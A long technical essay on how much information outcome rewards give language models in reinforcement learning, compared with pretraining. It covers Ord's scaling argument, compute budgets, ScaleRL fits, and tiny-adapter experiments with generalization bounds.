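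Ord cautions that both figures are upper bounds, so their ratio may differ from the ratio of what a model actually learns. Graded rewards could deliver more than one bit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them. He also grants that much of the information in web text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, has little value.

He still thinks the gap is real, and his argument is good. If reinforcement learning taught a model as much per token as pretraining does at the million-token end, pretraining would have to leave less than one bit in the model for every million tokens of text. For GPT-4 that would be less than 10⁷ bits in total, or 1.25 megabytes, about as much as the plain text of two novels. A model that can answer questions on medicine, law and the plots of thousands of books has clearly stored more than that.

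Ord suggests that reinforcement learning succeeds because it teaches narrow skills deeply, and that the shortage of information shows up as a lack of breadth. He cites DeepMind's Atari-playing agents, which became superhuman at individual games but usually got worse at learning one game after training on another. The comparison is imperfect because those agents started from nothing, while a language model starts with broad knowledge that reinforcement learning can draw on. Developers have had to add breadth deliberately. xAI reported a massive effort to collect checkable tasks in many domains beyond mathematics and coding, and DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments for V3.2. Ord's hypothesis predicts such efforts, but developers would also want more varied tasks if skills transferred well between them.

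### A worked budget

An illustrative run of 10²⁶ FLOP shows what these ratios mean in total. Epoch AI put the largest training runs of 2025 above that level. Suppose the model has 10¹¹ active parameters, about twice as many as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training on it afterwards takes about 6 more, 2 to run the model over the text again and 4 to compute the corrections. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, the budget pays for

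10²⁶ / (8 × 10¹¹) = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ tokens.

Pretraining doesn't require the model to generate text and uses 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the same budget covers 1.67 × 10¹⁴ tokens. The table is based on assumed values of one bit per episode for reinforcement learning and 1 to 3 bits per token for pretraining.

| Use of 10²⁶ FLOP | Episodes | Most bits available | As a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 10,000-token episodes | 1.25 × 10¹⁰ | 1.25 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 GB |
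| Reinforcement learning, million-token episodes | 1.25 × 10⁸ | 1.25 × 10⁸ | 16 MB |
| Pretraining | none | 1.7 to 5 × 10¹⁴ | 21 to 62 TB |

Pretraining provides between 13,000 and 40,000 times as many bits as reinforcement learning with short episodes, and between 1.3 million and 4 million times as many as with long ones. The gap per dollar is wider. By Denain and Wu's method, at $2 per GPU-hour, 10²⁶ FLOP on H800s cost about $225 million at 25% of peak speed and about $560 million at 10%. If pretraining runs at 25% and reinforcement learning at 10%, the ratios per dollar are about 2.5 times as large.

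Long episodes would do somewhat worse than the table indicates. The figure of 8 FLOP leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to all the earlier ones, which takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. An agent also reads files and test results, which take compute to process but add no episodes. The pretraining row assumes about eleven times as much text as the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used for V3, and a developer who had to repeat text to reach that amount would get fewer new bits from each pass.

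R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes could carry at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, or 0.67 megabytes, which was enough for its 62-point gain on AIME. The illustrative run has about 2,300 times as many episodes if they are short, but only 23 times as many if each is a million tokens long. Reinforcement learning for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning consisted of only 90 updates, each on 64 problems with 8 attempts per problem, so the rewards could deliver at most 46,080 bits about correctness, less than 6 kilobytes. Phi-4-reasoning had already gained much of its ability from fine-tuning on o3-mini's reasoning, so it is poor evidence of what 6 kilobytes can achieve from scratch. R1-Zero is better evidence because it started directly from a base model. If less than a megabyte was enough for competition mathematics, the 1.6 gigabytes from short episodes should be plenty for many skills of similar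 size, but the 16 megabytes from million-token episodes would not cover very many.

The supply of episodes also can't keep growing as it did between o1 and o3. Epoch AI expected reinforcement learning compute to grow tenfold every few months until it reached the scale of the largest training runs, then to grow with total training compute, at about fourfold a year. Meanwhile, developers are moving to longer tasks. Ord cites METR's finding that the length of tasks models can complete doubled every seven months, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. If episodes lengthen at the same rate, fourfold growth in compute allows only about 20% more episodes each year. METR's more recent measurements show task length doubling faster, and at that pace the number of episodes would fall even as compute grew. Developers can avoid this by mixing short tasks with long ones, but the limit would still apply to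 the long tasks.

Composer 2 illustrates how a single reward can cover more text. When the model runs out of space on a hard task, it writes a summary and continues from that, sometimes several times. Cursor then applies the final reward to every token in the chain, including the summaries.

### Why the real total is lower

Training gets one bit per episode only if the model's pass rate is 50% on every question, not just on average. Suppose a model always solves a third of its training questions, never solves another third, and solves the rest half the time. Its average pass rate is 50%, but only the last third provides any information, so the 1.6 gigabytes shrink to about 0.5. The other two thirds still use compute, but the attempts in each group all pass or all fail, so every advantage is zero.

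Training for reliability has the same problem. Ord notes that many practical uses need success rates above 99%. At exactly 99%, a reward carries 0.08 bits on average. A developer trying to remove the last failures therefore needs at least twelve times as many episodes per bit as at 50%.

Attempts that are all correct may still receive different rewards. Cursor also rewarded coding style and penalised long solutions, so Composer 2 could learn from a group in which every attempt solved the task. It could learn brevity and style from such a group, but not how to solve harder tasks. Cursor did not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation because that would greatly magnify these small differences in reward.

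Overlap between lessons lowers the total further. For rewards r₁ to rₙ, with the text of the attempts known, the information adds up as

H(r₁, …, rₙ) = H(r₁) + H(r₂ | r₁) + … + H(rₙ | r₁, …, rₙ₋₁),

where each term counts only what the earlier rewards left unpredictable. Suppose a model fails a thousand physics problems because it forgets to convert units. The first few failures reveal that unconverted units lead to wrong answers. After that, anyone who saw the same mistake in an attempt could predict its reward, and the remaining failures add almost nothing. The one-bit limit counts all thousand rewards in full.

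For questions with one short answer, the logarithmic ceiling on a group also applies. R1-Zero's training used 332,800 groups of 16 attempts. If every question had a single correct answer, each group could carry at most log₂(17) ≈ 4.1 bits about that answer, and the total would be at most 1.4 million bits instead of 5.3 million. Some of the questions were programming tasks, which have the higher limit, so the ceiling for the actual run is between the two totals.

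The supply of tasks also limits how many bits the reward can provide. A whole number from 0 to 999 carries less than 10 bits, so a question with such an answer can't supply more, however many attempts the model makes. Patel and AJ report that Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-answer pairs for the first reinforcement-learning stage of its Qwen model. If every answer had been a number in that range, the answers together would have contained less than 5 kilobytes. A program or a piece of research has many more possible results than a three-digit number, so a checker for open-ended tasks can supply many more bits per task.

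Cursor never trains on the same prompt twice. Under that rule, the illustrative run, with 16 attempts per task, would need 780 million different tasks for short episodes and 7.8 million for long ones. DeepSeek generated 85,000 prompts for agents when it trained V3.2. The run would go through those prompts about 9,200 times with short episodes and about 92 times with long ones. A developer with 10²⁶ FLOP to spend would probably run short of new tasks long before compute.

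Repeated attempts are still useful, however. After the first success on a short-answer question, later rewards contain no new information about the checker. But the optimiser doesn't store a list of answers, so it uses each later reward to make successful lines of working more likely, and the model can keep improving at a question long after the rewards stop adding new bits.

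## What more reinforcement-learning compute has bought

The number of bits an outcome reward carries limits how much reinforcement learning can teach a model, but it doesn't predict how far the model's scores will rise. Leading developers publish few measurements of that rise. Ord's essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) is the best-known attempt to interpret them.

### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

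OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME problems. One plots accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against inference compute, which the model uses while answering and which grows with the length of its reasoning. Both compute axes are logarithmic and have no numbers, but Ord reads each as covering a factor of about 100.

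Over that range, extra inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while extra training raised it from about 33% to 66%. The training line is about half as steep, so climbing from 20% to 80% would take about four tenfold increases instead of two, or 10,000 times the compute instead of 100. Without rounding, the training figures give 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times the compute. A later chart, from the launch of o3, shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, close to the 16.5 in the first chart.

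Accuracy curves flatten near 0% and 100%, so the two lines might differ only because they cover different parts of the same S-shaped curve. Converting accuracy to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), largely removes that effect, and the gain from inference is still twice the gain from training. Ord also compares finished models. o1 had about a tenth of o3's reinforcement-learning compute and needs about three times as many tokens to match o3, as the two slopes predict. On two benchmarks, o3 also needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. That would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute, but Ord infers the increase from the pattern, so this comparison can't confirm the pattern.

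He then extends the estimate to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last, and earlier estimates equate such a step with about 1,000 times more inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, matching that gain would take 1,000,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. This figure is much less certain than the 10,000, because its exponent comes from multiplying two rough ratios. If reinforcement learning needed only 1.5 times as many tenfold increases as inference, the factor would be about 32,000.

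### The price of another tenfold increase

Slow progress per tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute matters little as long as each increase adds little to total training compute. If reinforcement learning uses r times as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by (1 + 10r)/(1 + r).

| Reinforcement learning ÷ pretraining, before | Total training compute after a tenfold increase |
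|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.09 times as much |
| 0.1 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 9.2 times |

Ord uses the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3, which produced a large gain for perhaps a tenth more compute. The third row is the position xAI claimed for Grok 4. Ord concluded that one more tenfold increase might follow GPT-5, and that scaling would no longer be cheap after that. A further 1,000,000-fold increase from parity would require a million data centres the size of the one that held Grok 4's 200,000 GPUs.

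Whether a tenfold increase from parity is worthwhile also depends on how much people use the model. By Ord's estimate, the increase lets the model reach the same score with a third of the tokens, which cuts the cost of answering by two thirds. If the whole training run originally cost T, the increase adds 4.5T, so it pays for itself if the developer would otherwise spend at least about 6.75T on answering questions over the model's life. Ord notes that developers were already spending more on running models than on training them, so a heavily used model could reach that threshold. A second tenfold increase would add another 45T and save much less, because only a third of the original cost of answering would be left to cut.

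### Gains that come through longer reasoning

According to Ord, most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from longer reasoning, not from better answers at a given length. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumes was its starting point. He drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different reasoning lengths and measured how far the older model's score fell below it. He attributed that gap to better answers at the same length, and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

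| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The table shows who pays for the gains more clearly than what caused them. On MATH, the longest reasoning was about 30 times the length of the older model's, and a user pays for those tokens with every question. But the table doesn't include a score for the older model reasoning at that length. If the older model would have gained nothing from the extra tokens, all 34 points on MATH depended on reinforcement learning, because the training made long reasoning useful. If it would have gained 20 points, only 14 depended on the training. Ord accepts that training unlocked the longer reasoning, so classifying 82% of the gain as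 "inference" doesn't show that the training did little.

### A constant penalty does not flatten the curve

Ord wrote that this poor scaling fits the small amount of information in outcome rewards, which he puts at less than a ten-thousandth of what pretraining supplies per FLOP. In the discussion that followed his essay, a reader objected that a constant penalty can't explain a shallower slope. Suppose a score rises as a + b × log₁₀(C), where C is compute. If every FLOP is worth only a ten-thousandth as much, the score becomes

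a + b × log₁₀(C/10,000) = (a − 4b) + b × log₁₀(C).

The line moves down by 4b, which is equivalent to moving it right by four tenfold increases in compute, and each further tenfold increase still adds b. The line flattens only if the penalty grows during training.

Ord largely conceded the point. He said he had meant a qualitative connection between two large inefficiencies, and agreed that the theory didn't have quite the right form to explain the charts. He still thought longer episodes explained part of the slope. During R1-Zero's training, the average attempt grew roughly linearly from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many updates. A score that gains a fixed amount from each tenfold increase in updates then gains half as much from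 each tenfold increase in compute.

That explains a factor of two, but Ord's comparison with pretraining sets six tenfold increases against two, which is a factor of three. The objector guessed that the real factor would turn out to be between 1.5 and 2, partly because some of the other causes could be fixed. Rewards become less informative as accuracy approaches 100%, and a model can overfit to a small set of problems, but new and harder tasks reduce both effects. Developers had expanded compute first because it was cheap, and would have more reason to buy tasks as compute became expensive.

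Developers can also partly control the growth in length. Meta penalised long thinking when training its model Muse Spark (*Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). On AIME, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its solutions again and improved further. So a higher score doesn't always require a longer episode, although the final stage suggests that length keeps helping after the model has cut unnecessary reasoning.

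### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer outputs, but is cautious about the 10,000-fold figure. The charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and outsiders can't see the details that affect such slopes. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement-learning compute efficiently while it was a small part of total costs. The reply cites *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that better algorithms change the slope. In that paper's comparison, a recipe called ScaleRL improved more than twice as fast as GRPO per tenfold increase in compute.

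A doubled slope would cut Ord's estimate from four tenfold increases to two, or from a factor of 10,000 to 100. However, the comparison is weaker than it looks because it comes from much smaller runs than o1 or o3, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and the GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its o1 recipe was closer to GRPO or to ScaleRL.

Epoch AI also doubts that longer reasoning will stay expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on them. The saving also applies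 only to a fixed level of ability, so a developer at the frontier still pays the full price of long reasoning on the hardest tasks the newest model can do.

### The ScaleRL experiments

Khatri and colleagues could control what Ord had to infer. Working mostly at Meta, they spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement-learning runs with known compute, largely on a model with 8 billion parameters. The model trained on about 52,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. Every 100 updates, the researchers measured its average pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had held back from the same collection. They described the results with the formula

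R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B).

R is the pass rate after C units of compute, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the curve approaches with unlimited compute. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain. B controls how steep the curve is at that midpoint.

With R₀ = 0.3, A = 0.6, B = 1 and Cmid = 1,000, the fraction Cmid/C is 1 at C = 1,000. The model has then gained half of the 0.3 between R₀ and A, so its pass rate is 0.45. At C = 10,000 it has gained 0.3/1.1, and its pass rate is 0.573. Another tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.024. The table compares this curve with two others that start from the same pass rate.

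| Compute | A = 0.6, B = 1, Cmid = 1,000 | A = 0.6, B = 2, Cmid = 1,000 | A = 0.7, B = 1, Cmid = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.327 | 0.303 | 0.304 |
| 1,000 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.336 |
| 10,000 | 0.573 | 0.597 | 0.500 |
| 100,000 | 0.597 | 0.600 | 0.664 |

Doubling B lets the model reach 0.597 with a tenth of the compute but doesn't change the ceiling. The recipe in the last column looks much worse than the others at 1,000 and 10,000 and only later overtakes them, so a developer choosing after a short trial would reject it. This is why Khatri and colleagues put the ceiling ahead of speed when they chose between methods. The formula also makes the objection to Ord precise, because a constant penalty on every unit of compute multiplies Cmid and leaves A and B unchanged.

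The researchers first tested one design choice at a time, in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Numerical precision had one of the largest effects. The software that generates the attempts and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the update depends on the ratio between the two. Calculating the model's last layer in 32-bit arithmetic reduced the mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The rule for limiting large updates also affected the ceiling, which was clearly higher with CISPO than with DAPO's clipping. DAPO's clipping can remove a token's contribution entirely when its probability has moved too far, whereas CISPO caps the token's weight and keeps the contribution. Training that dropped problems once the model had solved them in at least 90% of its attempts also had a clearly higher ceiling.

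Other choices barely changed the ceiling. Results were similar whether advantages were divided by the standard deviation of the group, by that of the whole batch, or not at all, even though this choice changes how much weight hard problems receive. Generating new attempts while training continued, instead of alternating between generation and training, mainly saved time. The paper is inconsistent on this point, because an appendix says that it also raised the ceiling.

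ScaleRL combines the best options. To see whether each still mattered, the researchers reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings were within about 0.02 of one another, the margin they had estimated from three repeats of the same run. Going back to DAPO's clipping, for example, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 without a clear effect on A. A change that raises the ceiling of a poor recipe may therefore only speed up a good one, because a choice's effect on the ceiling depends on the rest of the recipe.

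### How far the predictions reached

Larger changes to the setup did move the ceiling of the finished recipe. The values below are the paper's fits, with Cmid in GPU-hours.

| ScaleRL run | Cmid | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-billion-parameter run | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Batches of 2,048 attempts instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
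| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Longer attempts and larger batches each took over four times as much compute to reach the halfway point, but each ended with a better result. The larger model beat the smaller one's best result with a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, then continued the run to 100,000. The measured pass rates followed the prediction closely. The predictions also held from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours with Scout, and from 8,000 to 16,000 in the runs that reversed one choice. These tests extend a run by a factor of two or three. They don't predict a large model's results from a small model's, as developers do with scaling laws in pretraining.

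These predictions are also easier tests than they appear from the GPU-hours. By the fitted formula, the longest run had already made 93% of its possible gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% at 100,000. Even if the model had started from a pass rate of zero, the second half of the run would have added only about three percentage points. The Scout run and the standard run had likewise made about 90% of their possible gain before the prediction began. The experiments show that a curve that has begun to flatten keeps flattening as the formula predicts, and that a good recipe stays stable for a very long time. Neither result was certain in advance, given that GRPO broke down within 6,000 GPU-hours. But the experiments give little evidence that anyone can find the ceiling from the steep part of a curve.

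The estimated ceiling also depends on the formula. When the researchers fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to data from the longest run, between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, they got a ceiling of 1.0. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered it to 0.74. The S-shaped formula gave 0.645 both times, close to where the run levelled off, so it is the better choice here. However, the two formulas become identical at high compute, and the power law gave the right value when fitted only to late data.

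### Why a fitted ceiling is not a limit on the method

The ceiling of 0.61 applies to one training setup. In the table above, the same model with the same kind of reward reached 0.645 when it could write longer attempts, so outcome rewards can teach a model of this size to solve more than 61% of such problems. Khatri and colleagues state their formula for a "fixed model and training data".

A ceiling could arise, for example, because problems on which every attempt fails produce no updates. Once training on the other problems no longer helps the model solve these, more passes through the same collection achieve little. In these experiments, extra compute went only to such passes. Adding problems of intermediate difficulty, allowing more tokens or starting from a better model would change the conditions that produced the plateau. The fitted value of A can't show how much such a change would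 help, because none of these conditions varied in the data.

A run that shows no sign of flattening may be too short to reveal a ceiling, and a score near 100% may mean only that the test is easy. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applied the same formula to problems solved over a training run in which the model also helps generate its own tasks. Refitting the formula 100 times with some data removed changed the estimated ceiling by only about 1%. Even so, the paper warns that the true ceiling is unknowable and that fits can't replace long runs. Refitting tests how much noise in the data affects the estimate, but it can't test whether the formula holds beyond the last measurement.

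### What studies in 2026 added

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested how well the early part of a training curve predicts the rest. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and a second on the same mathematics problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both the ScaleRL formula and a straight line against the logarithm of compute to the first 200 updates, and both fitted almost perfectly. They then continued training to 350 updates, nearly twice the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off and the line increasingly overpredicted its scores. A developer forecasting at update 200 could not have told from the quality of the fits that the two runs would diverge.

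Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on subjects they had not been trained on. Predictions held up well for mathematics and for the average score, but less well for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had mostly fitted curves to problems from the training collection that were held back from training, where predictions are most likely to succeed. Their finding that scores rise predictably may therefore not extend to the varied work that developers hope a large budget will improve.

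Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports steady gains for each tenfold increase in training updates, sustained over many thousands of them, from a model that had never seen reasoning traces before reinforcement learning. Meta's 2026 report on Muse Spark describes the same pattern on its training tasks and smooth gains on held-out tasks. The reports are valuable because their models are larger than those in the academic studies, but both count updates instead of compute. If attempts grow longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller gain than a tenfold increase in updates. The gains also cannot continue indefinitely on a test with a maximum score, and MAI-Thinking-1 finished at 97.0% on AIME 2025.

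Model size and pretraining affect how much a model gains from additional reinforcement learning, as well as how well it performs beforehand. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fine-tuned 54 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and found that larger ones generally gained more from the same compute and data. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied the amount of pretraining. To keep the compute manageable, they pretrained small models on records of human chess games, then trained them with reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding only completely correct solutions. Models with more pretraining scored higher after any given amount of reinforcement learning and gained more from each tenfold increase in it. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern on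 mathematics.

This weakens Ord's extrapolation in one respect. He holds pretraining fixed and scales up only reinforcement learning, using a slope measured on OpenAI's first reasoning models. If better pretraining steepens the slope, a later model would need less than 10,000 times the compute for the same improvement, though part of that improvement would come from pretraining. This also makes scaling up reinforcement learning alone look like a poor strategy, which is consistent with Ord's view.

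Shen and colleagues used their measurements to estimate how best to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In the best-performing runs of their 20-million-parameter model, reinforcement learning's share rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. Their fitted law puts the best share at about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million, each at the budget where that size first becomes the best choice. The increase is gradual, and most of the compute still goes to pretraining. Their largest simulated budget is 10²¹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the illustrative run in the previous section, and solving chess puzzles is a much narrower skill than a general model needs. A frontier developer therefore can't use these estimates to decide how to divide 10²⁶ FLOP, but the results do show that reinforcement learning can be a good use of a larger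 budget even if it returns little at a smaller one.

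## Why a few bits can change behaviour so much

R1-Zero gained 62 points on AIME from rewards that carried less than a megabyte of information about correctness. In a smaller run on MATH, a collection of competition problems, Thinking Machines had an 8-billion-parameter model make 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. Those rewards could carry at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes, while the model's weights fill about 16 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format. Training can also be as short as Phi-4-reasoning's 90 updates. Either a bit of reward is worth far more than a bit of ordinary text, or the model already had most of the ability, or the bit count leaves out something that training adds.

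### Training a handful of parameters

If training stores little information, a small number of parameters should be enough to hold it. LoRA makes this testable, because all it trains is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, which it adds to each weight matrix W. Apart from a constant factor, the new matrix is

W′ = W + BA.

The adapter's rank is the number of columns in B, and it determines how many parameters training can change. At rank 1, B has one column and A has one row. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, almost ten times the number of bits in the MATH rewards.

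Thinking Machines trained the base version of that model on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and searched for the best learning rate at each rank. Rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as full training, as far as they could tell given the noise. They chose Llama because the Qwen models' pretraining included data that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds. In a larger experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a larger and generally harder dataset. Adapters of different ranks and full training improved almost identically, including on AIME problems, and in both cases the model began to backtrack and check its work. In supervised fine-tuning, low-rank adapters fell behind once they ran out of capacity. Thinking Machines had expected the reinforcement-learning result from the bit count, so the result supports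 that explanation more strongly than if they had come up with it afterwards. They also predict that LoRA could reproduce R1-Zero's results, but they had not tried it.

*Structure Over Scale* reports that, with GRPO and moderate batch sizes, raising an adapter's rank past a threshold made training collapse suddenly and irrecoverably. Small adapters may therefore do well in some runs partly because they keep training stable, not only because they have little information to store.

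Morris and colleagues designed TinyLoRA to go far below 3 million parameters. They break each weight matrix into the directions along which it acts most strongly, written U, Σ and V, and in their main experiments keep only the top two. The new matrix is

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ,

where P₁ to Pᵤ are fixed random matrices and training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Many weight matrices can share the same numbers, so the total can go as low as one. Since U, Σ and V come from the model's own weights, the update can recombine directions that a matrix already uses heavily, but it can't add others.

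Training 13 such numbers with GRPO brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K, while supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached 83%. With 120 numbers, GRPO reached 95% and supervised training 84%. At 16 bits each, 13 numbers take up 208 bits, about as much as 70 tokens of text at Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token. The model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, so the rewards could carry up to 90,000 bits, of which the 13 numbers could store at most 208.

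The paper gives two scores for the model before training, so it is unclear how much the model improved. The text uses 76%, which implies a gain of 15 points. A table gives 88.2% before training and 91.8% after training 13 numbers in a separate run on harder problems, a gain of 3.6 points. The 88.2% comes from an earlier study, while 76% is also the table's score for the smaller 3-billion-parameter model. If 88.2% is right, supervised training of 13 numbers made the model worse.

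The results are clearer on harder tests. The table below shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks for two Qwen models, with each gain as a share of the gain from full training.

| Numbers trained | 7B-Instruct, average | Share of full gain | 7B-Math, average | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | – | 37.2 | – |
| 13 | 50.1 | 66% | – | – |
| 196 | 53.2 | 87% | 43.7 | 29% |
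| 392 | 54.4 | 95% | 52.8 | 70% |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 96% | 55.0 | 80% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 100% | 59.5 | 100% |

Qwen2.5-7B-Math had more room to improve, but small updates achieved less of that improvement. Even with 100,352 trained parameters, it finished 4.5 points behind full training, and on AIME 2024 it scored 30%, compared with 40% for full training. That gap is only three problems out of 30, and the scores for full training come from the earlier study, so part of the lead may reflect differences in set-up. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters.

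### A guarantee for small updates

A small update also makes it possible to prove that an improvement carries over to new questions. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived such guarantees for compressed versions of Qwen3.5-4B. A description of C bits can specify at most 2^C different updates, and the fewer there are to choose from, the less likely it is that one fits the training questions by luck. For right-or-wrong rewards, their guarantee is

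accuracy on new questions ≥ accuracy on training questions − (1 + 1/√n) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m).

Here m is the number of training questions, n is the number of attempts sampled for each, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 500,000 questions, 64 attempts each and δ = 0.05, an update of 8,000 bits (one kilobyte) lowers the guaranteed accuracy by about 8 points. An adapter with 3 million parameters at 16 bits each would lower it by about 650 points, leaving no guarantee. *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), a companion article from AIA Labs, the AI group of the investment firm Bridgewater, puts the usable update size at a few kilobytes.

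Zhu, Alur and Kang compressed the update to a few kilobytes for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above the base model's and only 6% to 11% below the compressed model's actual accuracy. An update that small cannot store the answers to half a million questions, so the model must have learned something that many of the questions share.

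The researchers found these updates by first training an ordinary rank-64 adapter on outcome rewards. They then trained a TinyLoRA adapter to match the larger adapter's token probabilities on text that the model wrote with the tiny adapter, and rounded the tiny adapter's numbers to five levels. The result kept 84% to 97% of the larger adapter's accuracy. When they trained the tiny adapter directly on rewards instead, the guarantee fell by 15% on average. So most of what reinforcement learning achieved fits in a few kilobytes, but it was easier to find with more parameters and feedback on every token.

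Zhu, Alur and Kang conclude that their method gives the base model new capabilities. The guarantee doesn't establish this, because it concerns the success rate of single attempts. A model could pass the same test just by doing more reliably what the base model already did occasionally. The guarantee also covers questions from a source not used in training only if the developer has labelled examples from that source.

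### Sorting useful habits from accidents

Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning needs few parameters because rewards separate the parts of a solution that affect the answer from the parts that don't. Supervised training makes the model imitate every token of a solution, including irrelevant wording. In reinforcement learning, credit for such wording cancels out over many attempts and credit for useful habits adds up.

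Outcome rewards can quickly provide strong evidence that a habit is connected with success. Suppose a model checks its arithmetic in half of its attempts, and succeeds 55% of the time when it does and 45% when it doesn't. Each attempt provides only 1 − H(0.55) ≈ 0.007 bits of evidence that checking and success are connected. After 1,000 attempts that comes to about 7 bits, or odds of roughly 150 to 1 in favour of a connection if the odds started even. R1-Zero made that many attempts in two updates. The same 1,000 rewards also provide evidence about every other habit that varies between attempts.

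A small change in a model's habits can have a large effect on long problems. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it solves the problem in 12% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 82%. A model that starts checking each step could improve this much without learning any new mathematics.

The comparison with supervised training supports this explanation less than it seems to. The supervised runs trained the model on the dataset's own answers, so besides lacking rewards, they had to teach it someone else's way of writing. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on the model's own outputs might work differently, and Zhu, Alur and Kang's experiments suggest that it does. They trained tiny adapters with feedback on every token of the model's own text, and on mathematics these got 10% more reward than adapters trained directly on outcome rewards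 for the same number of steps. Detailed feedback can therefore work well in a very small update if the text is already close to what the model would write. The unfamiliar text probably caused part of the supervised runs' trouble.

### Bits about the goal

A related explanation is that a reward carries information only about what the developer wants, while much of the information in a text is about its wording. If one bit in a thousand affects whether the answer is right, a 3,000-bit worked solution contains three useful bits, compared with one in the reward.

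In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the information in a dataset is structure that a model with limited computing power can learn, and how much is detail that it can't predict. In web text, chess games and small images, the learnable structure was a tiny fraction of the total, although text had the most. Their models had at most 160 million parameters, and larger ones would normally extract more. Still, the result supports the view that a raw count of bits greatly overstates what a model learns from text.

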